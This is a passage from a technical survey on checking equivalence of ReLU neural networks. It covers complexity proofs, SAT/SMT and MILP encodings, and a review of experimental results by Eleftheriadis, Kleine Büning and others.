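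Katz and colleagues therefore added a gadget ReLU(δ − x) + ReLU(x + δ − 1) to each input, with a small δ, and required its output to lie between 0 and δ. They meant this to force x close to 0 or 1, but every x from 0 to 1 meets the requirement. For example, x = 0.5 gives an output of 0. Sälzer and Lange instead use ReLU(0.5 − x) + ReLU(x − 0.5) − 0.5. This equals |x − 0.5| − 0.5, which is 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1, so requiring an output of 0 allows only truth assignments.

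### Certificates for a disagreement between two networks

The same kind of certificate works for two networks. Fixing the phase of every neuron in R and T makes their outputs r and t linear on a polytope within X, and solving a few LPs then shows whether the networks disagree anywhere on that polytope.

For exact equivalence, we maximise rᵢ − tᵢ and tᵢ − rᵢ for each output i. The networks differ on the polytope if any of these maxima is above 0. For ε-equivalence in the L∞ norm, we solve the same LPs and compare the maxima with ε.

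The L1 norm is a sum of absolute values, so the certificate also gives a sign sᵢ, either 1 or −1, for each output. One LP then maximises the sum of all sᵢ(rᵢ − tᵢ). This sum equals the norm when the signs are right and is smaller otherwise, so wrong signs never produce a false counterexample.

The L2 norm needs a different addition because an LP cannot maximise it. The norm is convex, so its maximum over a polytope is reached at a vertex, and the certificate also lists the constraints that meet at such a vertex. Solving these as linear equations gives the vertex, whose coordinates are again short. We can then compare the squared norm with ε² to avoid the square root.

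The 2021 proof for ε-equivalence by Teuber and colleagues used the counterexample itself as the certificate, so it had the same gap as the proof by Katz and colleagues. In 2024 Teuber and colleagues pointed this out and adopted the repair by Sälzer and Lange.

For top-1 equivalence, we take each class k in turn and add the constraints rₖ ≥ rᵢ for all i, which restrict the polytope to inputs where k has R's highest output. We then maximise tⱼ − tₖ for every other class j. A positive maximum means that, at some input where k is a top class of R, T's output for j is higher than its output for k.

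A fixed tie-break makes some of the conditions strict. For example, if ties go to the lower index, class 2 beats class 1 only if its output is strictly higher. LPs do not allow strict inequalities, but we can replace each condition a < b with a + δ ≤ b, using one shared variable δ between 0 and 1, and maximise δ. The strict conditions have a common solution exactly when the maximum is above 0.

### A pair of networks that differ by ε only at solutions

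To prove that ε-equivalence is coNP-hard, Teuber and colleagues translate the single-network problem into it. Given N, its constraints and some ε > 0, they let R be N itself. T computes N(x) + d*, where d* is a number that is at least ε exactly when x satisfies all the constraints. T computes d* in three steps:

1. For each input constraint c·x ≤ b, T computes ReLU(c·x − b + ε), and for each output constraint c·y ≤ b it computes ReLU(c·N(x) − b + ε). Each of these numbers is above ε exactly when x violates the constraint.
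2. T combines the numbers in pairs with the gadget ReLU(a + ReLU(b − a)), which outputs the largest of a, b and 0. Repeating this leaves a single number d_max, the largest of them all. For 64 constraints it takes 63 gadgets in six rounds.
3. T computes d* = max(0, 2ε − d_max). If all constraints hold, then d_max ≤ ε and so d* ≥ ε. If any constraint fails, then d_max > ε and so d* < ε.

(T also has to carry x and N(x) forward to later layers. Two ReLU neurons can do this for any number s, because s = ReLU(s) − ReLU(−s).)

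For N(x) = ReLU(x), the constraints x ≤ 1 and y ≥ 0.5, and ε = 0.1, the construction gives these values:

| x | Number for x ≤ 1 | Number for y ≥ 0.5 | d_max | d* | R(x) | T(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | ReLU(−0.2) = 0 | ReLU(−0.1) = 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | ReLU(−0.4) = 0 | ReLU(0.1) = 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | ReLU(−0.6) = 0 | ReLU(0.3) = 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

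The outputs differ by 0.2 at x = 0.7, which satisfies both constraints, and are equal at x = 0.3, which violates y ≥ 0.5. An algorithm that decides ε-equivalence for this pair therefore also decides whether the constraints have a solution. T is only polynomially larger than N, so a fast algorithm for ε-equivalence would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP.

The input x = 0.5 satisfies y ≥ 0.5 with equality, and the gap there is exactly ε. It counts as a counterexample because Teuber and colleagues require the gap to be strictly less than ε. If the definition allows a gap of ε, a counterexample needs d* > ε, which happens exactly when every constraint holds strictly. The same construction then works if we start from a version of the single-network problem with strict inequalities. That version is also NP-complete, as the proof for top-1 equivalence will show.

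The choice of norm does not affect the hardness. If T adds d* to only one output, the gap is d* in L1, L2 and L∞.

### Exact equivalence needs a different construction

This construction does not work at ε = 0. Because d_max is never negative, 2ε − d_max is never positive, and d* is 0 everywhere. R and T then compute the same function whether or not the constraints have a solution, so comparing them cannot show whether a solution exists.

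Strict constraints, C₁x < b₁ and C₂y < b₂, solve this. Redefine d*(x) as the largest of all the differences c·x − b and c·N(x) − b, without cutting off negative values. It is the largest violation if any constraint fails, and it is negative exactly when every constraint holds strictly. The network

ReLU(−d*(x))

is therefore positive at every solution and 0 everywhere else. It is exactly equivalent to a network that always outputs 0 if and only if the constraints have no solution in X, so exact equivalence is coNP-hard.

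For the constraints x < 1 and y > 0.5 on the same N, d*(x) = max(x − 1, 0.5 − ReLU(x)). The network ReLU(−d*(x)) is 0 up to x = 0.5, rises to 0.25 at x = 0.75 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. The construction needs strict constraints because non-strict ones can have a solution where the network still outputs 0. For example, the only solution to y ≥ 0.5 and y ≤ 0.5 is x = 0.5, where d* is 0, so the network outputs 0 there as it does everywhere else.

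The result also implies that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can be guaranteed to estimate the largest gap between two networks to within a factor of 2, or even a million. Such an estimate must be 0 when the true gap is 0 and positive otherwise, so it would decide exact equivalence.

### Top-1 equivalence

The complexity of top-1 equivalence was open until Teuber and colleagues settled it in 2024. Their proof also relies on strict constraints, because a top-1 counterexample is an input where T's output for some other class is strictly greater than its output for R's class.

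With d*(x) defined as for exact equivalence, the two networks have two outputs each:

R(x) = (N(x)₁ + 1, N(x)₁ − 1),  T(x) = (d*(x), −d*(x)).

R always predicts class 1. T predicts class 2 exactly when d* < −d*, that is, when d* < 0, so the networks disagree exactly at the solutions. In the example, d* is −0.2 at x = 0.7, so T outputs (−0.2, 0.2) and predicts class 2. At x = 0.3, T outputs (0.2, −0.2) and agrees with R. With non-strict constraints, x = 0.5 would also be a solution, but T outputs (0, 0) there, and a tie is not a violation.

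T computes d* using max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a), again in pairs. (One line of the paper has a sign error in this formula, but the next line is correct.) We can make R as confident as we like by widening the gap between its two outputs, so deciding the property that requires agreement only where R is confident is just as hard.

It remains to show that the single-network problem is NP-hard with strict constraints. The repair by Sälzer and Lange requires a gadget to output exactly 0, which a strict inequality cannot express. Teuber and colleagues therefore allow inputs that are only close to 0 or 1. They first clip each input to the range from 0 to 1 with ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1). They then apply the gadget

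η − x + ReLU(2x − 1)

with a small tolerance η. For x between 0 and 1, its output is η minus the distance from x to the nearer of 0 and 1. Requiring a positive output leaves only inputs within η of 0 or 1, which stand for false and true.

These small errors pass through the formula but stay bounded. An Or gadget outputs more than 1 − η if at least one of its literals is true, and less than 3η if none is. With q clauses, the And gadget outputs more than q(1 − η) if the assignment makes the formula true, and less than q − 1 + 3η if it does not. These ranges do not overlap if η < 1/(q + 3). For two clauses and η = 0.1, a satisfying assignment gives more than 1.8 and any other gives less than 1.3, so the strict constraint "And is greater than 1.8" holds for exactly the satisfying assignments.

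The paper also requires the And output to be strictly below q. The proof should omit this bound, because an Or gadget outputs exactly 1 when two of its literals are true, so the And output can equal q on a satisfying assignment.

### Networks with one hidden layer

These constructions stack gadgets on top of N, so the networks are fairly deep. Whether shallow networks are easier to check depends on the kind of equivalence.

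Exact equivalence is easy to decide for networks R and T with one hidden layer. Their difference R − T also has one hidden layer, and each of its outputs has the form B + Σ aᵢ ReLU(wᵢ·x + bᵢ). Each neuron adds a kink along the hyperplane wᵢ·x + bᵢ = 0, which is a point in one dimension and a line in two. Kinks along different hyperplanes cannot cancel, so Stargalla and colleagues group the neurons by hyperplane and check each group separately. Within a group, each wᵢ·x + bᵢ is a multiple cᵢ of one common expression, and the kinks cancel exactly when Σ aᵢ|cᵢ| = 0. If they cancel in every group, the difference is linear, and a few evaluations show whether it is 0. On a box X, the test can skip hyperplanes that do not pass through the interior of X.

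For example, both terms of ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x)/2 have their kink at x = 0, with multiples 1 and 2. The kinks cancel because 1·1 − ½·2 = 0, and the function is 0 everywhere. The two networks in the running example differ by ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.1), whose kinks at 0 and 0.1 do not cancel, so the networks are not exactly equivalent.

For top-1 equivalence and ε-equivalence, one hidden layer is already enough for hardness. This follows from a network that Sälzer and Lange built for a 3SAT formula with p variables and q clauses. On the box where every input lies between 0 and 1, it computes

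g(x) = Σᵢ |xᵢ − ½| − Σⱼ ReLU(1 − uⱼ₁ − uⱼ₂ − uⱼ₃),

where uⱼ₁, uⱼ₂ and uⱼ₃ are the literals of clause j, each equal to some xᵢ or 1 − xᵢ. The first sum is at most p/2 and reaches p/2 only if every input is 0 or 1. The second sum subtracts a penalty for each clause that is not true. So g reaches p/2 exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

If the formula is not satisfiable, g never exceeds p/2 − 1. To prove this, let s be the total distance the inputs move when each is rounded to the nearer of 0 and 1. The first sum is then p/2 − s. The rounded assignment makes some clause false, so the three literals of that clause are all 0 after rounding. Assuming that each clause has three different variables, these literals added up to at most s before rounding. The penalty for the clause is therefore at least 1 − s, so g(x) ≤ p/2 − s − (1 − s) = p/2 − 1.

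This gap of 1 lets us prove hardness. For top-1 equivalence, let R always output (1, 0) and let T(x) = (0, g(x) − p/2 + ½). If the formula is satisfiable, T's second output reaches ½ at some input, where T predicts class 2. Otherwise, it is always at most −½, and T always agrees with R. For ε-equivalence, let R always output 0 and let T(x) = g(x) + q, which is never negative because each penalty is at most 1. The largest difference between the outputs is q + p/2 if the formula is satisfiable and at most q + p/2 − 1 if it is not. With ε = q + p/2 − ½, the networks are therefore ε-equivalent exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. Dividing both outputs and ε by the same positive number gives any other positive tolerance.

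One more ReLU makes exact equivalence hard as well, because ReLU(g(x) − p/2 + ½) is 0 everywhere exactly when the formula is not satisfiable. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) uses the same step on a different network to show that exact equivalence is coNP-hard for networks with two hidden layers. The results by depth are therefore:

| Relation | One hidden layer | Two or more hidden layers |
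|---|---|---|
| Exact | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| ε-equivalence, ε > 0 | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Top-1 | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |

A smaller input region does not help in the worst case either. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, start from a graph whose edges have positive or negative weights. Splitting the nodes into two groups cuts the edges between the groups, and it is NP-complete to decide whether some split cuts edges with a positive total weight. Their network has one input per node and computes

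φ(x) = Σ wᵢⱼ|xᵢ − xⱼ|,

with one term for each edge and two ReLU neurons for each absolute value. If the inputs are 1 for one group and 0 for the other, φ is the total weight of the cut edges. For any other input, φ is a combination of such totals with non-negative coefficients, because every threshold between two input values splits the nodes into those above it and those below. So φ is positive somewhere exactly when a positive split exists.

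Since φ has no biases, halving x halves φ(x). If φ is positive anywhere, it is therefore also positive arbitrarily close to the origin, and changing the biases moves the origin to any point z in X. Deciding whether a network that always outputs (1, 0) is top-1 equivalent to one that outputs (0, φ(x − z)) is therefore hard on every box with positive side lengths, however small. Restricting X to a small region around a training image can make trained networks much easier to compare, because many neurons become stable. In this construction, no neuron becomes stable, because every neuron switches phase at z.

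### Networks with few inputs

All these proofs need networks with many inputs. If the number of inputs D and the number of hidden layers m are both fixed, an algorithm can go through all the linear pieces in polynomial time. A layer of n neurons switches phase along n hyperplanes, which divide D-dimensional space into at most

1 + n + C(n, 2) + … + C(n, D)

parts, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the n hyperplanes. For fixed D this grows like nᴰ. Within each part the sums of the next layer are linear in x, so its neurons divide the part in the same way. After m layers there are at most on the order of nᵐᴰ pieces.

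*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that lists all the pieces in about this time and solves an LP for each. The algorithm can decide whether a network computes the zero function. To compare R and T, we can apply it to a single network that computes R − T, where n is the combined width of R and T.

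Suppose R and T have one hidden layer each and 84 neurons in total. With two inputs, there are at most 3,571 pieces, and with five inputs, at most about 33 million. With 64 inputs, as in an 8×8-pixel image, the bound is practically the full 2⁸⁴. Enumeration is therefore realistic for a small controller with a few sensor readings, but for images it gives no useful guarantee.

Assuming the exponential time hypothesis, which is a standard assumption, Froese and colleagues rule out any algorithm whose running time grows like n² or n³ whatever D is, with D affecting only a constant factor. The hypothesis is that no algorithm can solve 3SAT with p variables in time 2^o(p), that is, with an exponent that grows more slowly than p.

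The proof starts from a graph in which each node has one of k colours. The problem is to decide whether the graph contains k nodes, one of each colour, that are all connected to each other. The network built from this graph has one hidden layer and only k inputs, one for each colour. The value of each input represents the node chosen for that colour. Each node is coded as a whole number, and the codes are chosen so that the sum of any two identifies the pair. A neuron that receives the sum of two inputs can therefore help to test whether the two chosen nodes are connected. The network's maximum output is k + k(k − 1)/2 if the k nodes exist, and at least 1 lower if they do not.

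Because of this gap, the network can replace g in the constructions above, so top-1 equivalence is hard for one hidden layer and exact equivalence for two, with only k inputs. Under the hypothesis, the exponent of n must then grow in proportion to the number of inputs, as it does in plain enumeration. Other methods can still be far faster than enumeration on particular networks, but for a fixed depth they cannot improve the worst case by much.

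Fixing the number of inputs does not make exact equivalence tractable either if the depth is unlimited. Froese and colleagues prove that, with unlimited depth, it is NP-hard to decide whether a network with a single input ever has a positive output. After a ReLU is added to the output, the network computes the zero function exactly when the original output is never positive, so exact equivalence is coNP-hard even for functions of one variable. Such functions can have exponentially many pieces, as in the zigzag, where the number of pieces quadruples with every layer.

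For a particular pair of networks, the number of unstable neurons also bounds the number of phase assignments to check, regardless of how many inputs or layers the networks have. Ten unstable neurons give at most 1,024 assignments, each checked with a few LPs.

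## Asking a SAT or SMT solver for a counterexample

A SAT or SMT solver can search for a counterexample once we write both networks and the disagreement we are looking for as a single formula. If the formula has no solution, the networks are equivalent.

The earliest complete version of this idea covers networks that can be described with Boolean variables alone, so a SAT solver is enough. Describing ReLU networks also takes arithmetic, which requires an SMT solver.

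### Binarised networks as counting constraints

In a binarised network, every weight and hidden-neuron output is 1 or −1. *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2017) translates such networks exactly into Boolean formulas. Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues found no other work on equivalence when they surveyed the field in *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (2018).

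A hidden neuron in such a network forms a weighted sum of its inputs, rescales it with constants fixed in training, and outputs 1 if the result is at least 0 and −1 otherwise. The rescaling is linear, so the neuron in effect compares a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ with a threshold C. (A negative scaling factor reverses the comparison.) Each product aᵢxᵢ is 1 if the input matches the weight and −1 if it does not. With p matches the sum is p − (n − p) = 2p − n, so the neuron outputs 1 exactly when

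p ≥ (C + n)/2.

Since p is a whole number, we can round the right-hand side up, and the neuron outputs 1 if at least that many inputs match their weights. For example, a neuron with weights 1, −1 and 1 and threshold 0.4 outputs 1 if p ≥ 1.7, so at least two inputs must match. If b₁, b₂ and b₃ are true for an input of 1 and false for −1, the neuron outputs 1 when at least two of b₁, ¬b₂ and b₃ are true, where ¬ means "not".

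SAT solvers usually accept only clauses, so Narodytska and colleagues encode the count of matching inputs with extra variables r(i, j), which mean "at least j of the first i inputs match". The variable r(i, j) is true if r(i − 1, j) is true, or if r(i − 1, j − 1) is true and input i matches. A neuron with 200 inputs that requires 100 matches needs about 20,000 of these variables. The formulas for their digit classifiers had 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses on average.

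The output layer computes a weighted sum plus a bias for each class, again with weights of 1 and −1. When we compare the outputs for two classes, the inputs that have the same weight in both sums cancel, so the comparison is another counting constraint. The predicted class is the one that has the larger output in every comparison, assuming no outputs tie.

To compare two networks, the formula describes both of them with the same input variables and adds the condition that their predicted classes o₁ and o₂ differ:

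N₁(x, o₁) and N₂(x, o₂) and o₁ ≠ o₂.

Suppose two networks each consist of the neuron above, except that the third weight is −1 in the second network. Each network predicts class 1 if its neuron outputs 1. The second neuron outputs 1 only if at least two of b₁, ¬b₂ and ¬b₃ are true. Setting all three variables to true satisfies the formula, because the sums are 1 and −1 and only the first exceeds 0.4.

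A modern SAT solver finds such assignments by setting one variable at a time and working out which other values follow. When it reaches a contradiction, it identifies a combination of values that caused it, adds a clause that rules out that combination for the rest of the search, and undoes some of its choices. If it reaches a contradiction with no choices left to undo, the formula has no solution.

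Narodytska and colleagues stated the equivalence formula, but their reported experiments tested robustness instead, meaning whether small changes to an image's pixels could make the network misclassify it. When each pixel could change by one grey level, the SAT solver settled 180 of 200 digit images within five minutes each, while an integer programming solver settled 130.

Kovásznai, Gajdár and Narodytska (2021) ran the missing experiment in *Portfolio solver for verifying Binarized Neural Networks*. They took a digit classifier with four hidden layers and 93% accuracy, and made 20 variants by flipping two randomly chosen weights in the output layer and 20 by flipping five. On a laptop, they ran MiniCARD, a SAT solver that handles counting constraints directly, in parallel with the SMT solver Z3. Within 300 seconds per case, the solvers settled 19 of the 20 cases with two flips, averaging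 92 seconds, and all 20 cases with five flips, averaging 65 seconds.

The paper doesn't report how many of these variants were equivalent to the original. Most of the solved cases were probably counterexamples, since the authors praise the results on satisfiable formulas and the task took less time with more flips. A flipped output weight changes one class's output by 2 on every input, so any input whose two highest outputs are close may be a counterexample. The formula also allowed every black-and-white image, including those that didn't resemble digits.

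### The formula for ReLU networks

Eleftheriadis and colleagues extended the approach to ReLU networks in 2022. Their formula has a variable for each input, weighted sum, hidden output and final output. The weighted sums are linear equations, and a hidden neuron with sum z and output h becomes

(z ≥ 0 and h = z) or (z < 0 and h = 0).

The last part of the formula is the negation of the chosen equivalence. If r and t are the outputs of R and T, the conditions are:

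- for exact equivalence, rᵢ ≠ tᵢ for at least one i
- for ε-equivalence in L1, |r₁ − t₁| + … + |rₙ − tₙ| ≥ ε
- for ε-equivalence in L∞, |rᵢ − tᵢ| ≥ ε for at least one i
- for top-1 equivalence, R predicts class i and T predicts class j, for some i ≠ j.

A network predicts class i if yᵢ is strictly greater than every output with a lower index and at least as great as every output with a higher index, so ties go to the lowest index. With ten classes, two networks can disagree in 90 ways, and the formula joins these with "or".

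An absolute value |d| is either d or −d, so it adds a case distinction much like a ReLU's. In L∞, one output differing by ε is enough for a counterexample, which gives 20 possible inequalities for ten outputs. In L1, the signs of all ten differences matter together, which gives 1,024 combinations.

The program does not support the L2 norm, which contains squares that take the formula out of linear arithmetic. Solvers for polynomial arithmetic exist, but they are generally much slower. The sigmoid, tanh and softmax functions contain exponentials, which most SMT solvers cannot handle. The lane-keeping networks use the "hard" tanh, which returns its input s when s is between −1 and 1, and otherwise returns the nearer of those two limits. This function has three linear pieces, so the formula describes it exactly. The networks were also trained with it, so a proof would apply to the real controllers.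 If an engineer swapped it in for an ordinary tanh after training, the proof would be about a different network.

### The running example as a formula

For R(x) = (ReLU(x), 0.5) and T(x) = (ReLU(x − 0.1), 0.5) on [−1, 1], the part of the formula that describes the networks is

−1 ≤ x ≤ 1
and z = x and [(z ≥ 0 and h = z) or (z < 0 and h = 0)]
and z′ = x − 0.1 and [(z′ ≥ 0 and h′ = z′) or (z′ < 0 and h′ = 0)]
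and r₁ = h and r₂ = 0.5 and t₁ = h′ and t₂ = 0.5.

Adding one more condition completes the formula for each notion of equivalence. The rows for ε-equivalence cover both the L1 and L∞ norms, which are the same for this pair.

| Notion | Added condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | r₁ ≠ t₁ or r₂ ≠ t₂ | counterexample, such as x = 1 |
| ε-equivalence, ε = 0.1 | r₁ − t₁ ≥ 0.1 or t₁ − r₁ ≥ 0.1 | counterexample, such as x = 1 |
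| ε-equivalence, ε = 0.2 | r₁ − t₁ ≥ 0.2 or t₁ − r₁ ≥ 0.2 | no solution, so equivalent |
| Top-1 | (r₁ ≥ r₂ and t₂ > t₁) or (r₂ > r₁ and t₁ ≥ t₂) | counterexample, such as x = 0.55 |

The result for ε = 0.1 follows the strict definition. With > in place of ≥, the formula has no solution.

Leofante and colleagues describe how an SMT solver decides such a formula by combining a SAT solver with a theory solver. The SMT solver first replaces each arithmetic statement with a true-or-false variable, and the SAT solver looks for an assignment that satisfies the logical structure. The theory solver then checks whether the chosen statements can all hold as arithmetic. If they cannot, it returns the statements that conflict, and the SAT solver adds a clause that forbids that combination.

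For ε = 0.2, the theory solver refutes all four combinations of phases:

- If both neurons are active, the gap is x − (x − 0.1) = 0.1.
- If only R's neuron is active, the gap is x, and x is below 0.1.
- If both neurons are inactive, the gap is 0.
- If only T's neuron is active, x must be below 0 and at least 0.1, which is impossible.

Learning from contradictions can make this better than plain enumeration. A contradiction that involves only k of n phases rules out 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ assignments. The impossible combination in the last case doesn't depend on the outputs or on any other neuron, so in a larger pair of networks that contained these two neurons, a single clause would remove a quarter of all phase assignments.

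### Identical networks and small changes

Eleftheriadis and colleagues ran their formulas on Z3, a general-purpose solver that doesn't handle ReLUs specially, as neural network verifiers such as Marabou do. They used a laptop with four cores and 12 GB of memory. For each classification task, they trained networks with one hidden layer and networks with two.

They first compared each network with an exact copy of itself, and Z3 proved every pair equivalent under all four notions. For the largest digit classifier with one hidden layer, which had 2,000 neurons in that layer and 1.59 million parameters, each proof took about eight minutes. For a classifier with two hidden layers of 2,000 neurons each and 5.6 million parameters in total, the proofs took 24 to 26 minutes.

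These runs were meant partly as a study of scale, but they are weak evidence of how the method scales. The largest classifier with one hidden layer had 200 times as many parameters as the smallest, and checking exact equivalence took 187 times as long. The time to search through the phases of thousands of neurons would not grow so evenly. Z3 probably needed no such search, because both copies have the same equations for the first layer. Simplification can establish that their sums are equal, then their hidden outputs, and finally their logits, which contradicts the required disagreement. Most of the time presumably went into building and simplifying the formula.

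A further experiment supports this explanation. It used the smallest digit classifier, which has ten hidden neurons and 7,960 parameters, and a copy with one or two parameters randomly altered. The time limit was ten minutes.

| Parameters altered | L1, ε = 5 | L∞, ε = 10 | Top-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | proof, 2.5 s | proof, 2.6 s | proof, 2.7 s |
| 1 | proof, 30 s | proof, 30 s | timeout |
| 2 | timeout | timeout | timeout |

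The pair with two alterations is not hard. Over 98% of the parameters are weights in the first layer, so both alterations were probably there. If so, at least eight neurons have the same sums in both networks, which leaves at most twelve different sums and 2¹² = 4,096 phase assignments. For L∞, each assignment takes 20 small LPs.

An estimate by hand might even be enough to rule out an L1 gap of 5. The paper gives a range of 10⁻⁶ to 0.1 for the alterations. If that range describes their size, each one moves a neuron's sum by at most 0.1, because pixel values lie between 0 and 1. The gap could then reach 5 only if the weights from the affected neurons to the outputs averaged at least 2.5 in absolute value. The formula contains all this information, but it doesn't state a bound on the difference between corresponding neurons, and Z3 did not find a proof in time.

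### Networks with different architectures

The other experiments compared separately trained networks. For the task of spotting three ones in a row among ten bits, they paired each network that had one hidden layer with one that had two, again with a ten-minute limit. In the table, "c" means a counterexample, "p" means a proof, and a dash means the run exceeded the time or memory limit.

| Hidden neurons | Exact | L1, ε = 5 | L∞, ε = 10 | Top-1 |
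|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 5 + 5 | c, 0.04 s | p, 35 s | p, 48 s | c, 0.23 s |
| 20 and 10 + 10 | c, 0.08 s | c, 0.2 s | p, 157 s | c, 0.4 s |
| 35 and 15 + 15 | c, 0.12 s | p, 385 s | p, 531 s | p, 182 s |
| 50 and 20 + 20 | c, 0.19 s | c, 245 s | – | c, 86 s |
| 100 and 30 + 30 | c, 0.35 s | – | – | c, 240 s |
| 150 and 40 + 40 | c, 0.5 s | – | – | c, 450 s |
| 200 and 50 + 50 | c, 0.75 s | – | – | – |
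| 300 and 60 + 60 | c, 1.13 s | – | – | – |

The largest pair for which the solver found any proof has 65 hidden neurons in total. In the first and third rows, the L∞ proof took longer than the L1 proof, even though the L1 claim is stronger (a gap below 5 in L1 is also below 10 in L∞). The time therefore depends on how the solver happens to search as well as on how strong the claim is. Running the L1 check first, and skipping L∞ when the L1 check succeeds, would have saved nearly nine minutes on the third pair.

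There are only 1,024 strings of ten bits, so enumeration is the better method for this task. Running both networks on every string would settle all four notions for bit inputs in well under a second. The paper calls the inputs bit vectors, but the only input constraints it describes are lower and upper limits on real numbers. The many timeouts also suggest that the solver had to consider values between 0 and 1. If so, the proofs cover far more inputs than the task needs, and a counterexample such as (0.3, 0.8, …) would not matter to anyone who uses the network on bits.

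The handwritten-digit experiments compared five pairs of networks with 10 to 200 neurons in each hidden layer. Z3 found counterexamples to exact equivalence in 2 to 45 seconds. Of the 15 checks for the other three notions, 14 produced a counterexample within two minutes and one ran out of memory, so there were no proofs. The largest pair has 600 hidden neurons, more than nine times as many as the largest pair with a proof in the bit task.

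The lane-keeping controllers on which Z3 timed out at a tolerance of 0.5 were versions of one network after 30, 35 and 40 training epochs. Z3 took only two seconds to show that any two versions were not exactly equivalent.

Disproving equivalence is faster than proving it because the solver can stop at the first phase assignment that contains a counterexample, while a proof has to exclude every assignment. When networks disagree on much of X, almost any assignment that real inputs produce will contain a counterexample. Separately trained networks differ numerically on nearly every input, so running both on one random image could refute exact equivalence. The quick counterexamples are therefore weak evidence that the solver is useful. It improves on testing when it proves equivalence or finds rare disagreements, but the experiments include few proofs and don't deliberately test rare disagreements.

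These figures come from the preprint of March 2022. Eleftheriadis and colleagues presented the work at the FORMATS conference in Warsaw that September.

### Choosing the precision of a quantised network

*CEG4N* uses an equivalence check as one step in designing a network that stores each layer's weights in as few bits as possible without changing the predicted class. With n bits, the weights in a layer become whole-number multiples of a step size, which is the width of their range divided by 2ⁿ − 1. If the range is −1 to 1, a weight of 0.7 becomes 0.571 with three bits, 0.667 with four and 0.698 with eight.

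The method repeats three steps:

1. A genetic algorithm, which improves candidate solutions by random variation and selection, looks for the smallest total number of bits. Each layer gets between 2 and 52. The quantised network has to predict the same class as the original on a stored set of inputs, which at first contains ordinary samples.
2. The program writes both networks as C code. ESBMC, a verifier for C programs that relies on SMT solving, then searches a box around a sample for an input on which the predicted classes differ.
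3. If ESBMC finds such an input, the program adds it to the stored set and returns to the first step. Otherwise it accepts the quantised network.

Splitting the work this way makes sense because testing a candidate on stored inputs takes much less computation than a proof. Each counterexample also rules out every later candidate that makes the same error. If even 52 bits per layer fail the check, the method stops without a solution.

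The experiments used one sample from each output class as the centre of a box. *CEG4N* found solutions for small classifiers of flowers and wheat grains, and for five aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLU neurons each. The runs took a few minutes. The small classifiers needed 2 to 4 bits per layer, and the collision-avoidance networks needed 5 to 14. Z3 failed on far smaller pairs. The solver could handle 300 neurons here probably because the boxes are small, and many neurons are stable on a small region.

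For two networks that classify digits, the method succeeded when at most ten of the 784 pixels could vary, and timed out when all of them could. It accepted the first candidate in every successful run, so the experiments never show a counterexample leading to a better choice of bits, which is the method's main idea.

The proofs also cover only the chosen boxes. Quantisation lowered the flower classifier's accuracy from 93.3% to 83.3% and one digit classifier's from 92.0% to 86.7%. Since top-1 equivalence preserves accuracy, each of these quantised networks must predict a different class from its original for some test samples outside the boxes.

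## Searching for the largest disagreement with mixed integer programming

An SMT solver stops at the first counterexample it finds, even if the outputs there differ by barely more than ε. Mixed integer linear programming can search for the largest disagreement instead. Kleine Büning and colleagues used it this way in 2020 for the notions of equivalence they had defined. Teuber and colleagues later named the 2020 method MILPEquiv.

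### One ReLU as linear inequalities

A MILP contains only linear constraints, so it cannot list the two phases of a neuron with sum s and output h as alternatives, as an SMT formula does. It needs a binary variable δ, which is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive, and two numbers L < 0 < U such that s stays between L and U for every input in X. Six inequalities then describe the neuron:

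| Inequality | With δ = 1 | With δ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| h ≥ 0 | h ≥ 0 | h ≥ 0 |
| h ≥ s | h ≥ s | h ≥ s |
| h − s ≤ −L(1 − δ) | h ≤ s | no effect |
| h ≤ Uδ | no effect | h ≤ 0 |
| s ≥ L(1 − δ) | s ≥ 0 | no effect |
| s ≤ Uδ | no effect | s ≤ 0 |

With δ = 1, the output must be at least s and at most s, so h = s. With δ = 0, it must be at least 0 and at most 0, so h = 0. The last two rows require the phase to match the sign of s, but they follow from the other four. For example, h ≥ s and h ≤ Uδ together give s ≤ Uδ. This encoding is called big-M, after the letter textbooks use for large constants such as U and −L.

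If L or U is wrong, the constraints exclude inputs that belong to X, and the method may certify a false equivalence. Loose limits are safe, but they make the problem harder to solve and can cause numerical errors. By default, Gurobi, the solver Kleine Büning and colleagues used, accepts a value within 10⁻⁵ of a whole number as whole. If U is 10,000, Gurobi accepts a δ of 10⁻⁵ as 0, but h ≤ Uδ still allows an output of up to 0.1.

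Interval arithmetic gives valid limits quickly, working layer by layer from the limits on the inputs. If the limits show that a neuron is stable, it needs no binary variable. Suppose a second-layer neuron has the sum

ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.1) − 0.2

on [−1, 1]. Interval arithmetic puts this sum between −1.1 and 0.8, so the neuron looks unstable. The true range is −0.2 to −0.1, so the neuron is always inactive. To find such cases, Kleine Büning and colleagues also maximise and minimise each neuron's sum with a small MILP that covers only two layers, and stop each of these runs after 20 seconds.

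### Branch and bound on the running example

The complete program is

maximise d
subject to r = R(x), t = T(x), d = f(r, t) and x in X,

where the first two constraints stand for the encodings of the two networks, and f measures how badly the outputs r and t violate the chosen equivalence. For ε-equivalence, f is the norm of r − t. The maximum is the smallest ε for which the networks are ε-equivalent, so one run answers the question for every tolerance. It also shows an engineer how far the networks are from meeting a requirement.

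For the running example, we first maximise r₁ − t₁, which equals h − h′, where h and h′ are the outputs of the two hidden neurons. R's neuron has the sum x and the limits L = −1 and U = 1, so its output must satisfy h ≤ δ and h ≤ x + 1 − δ.

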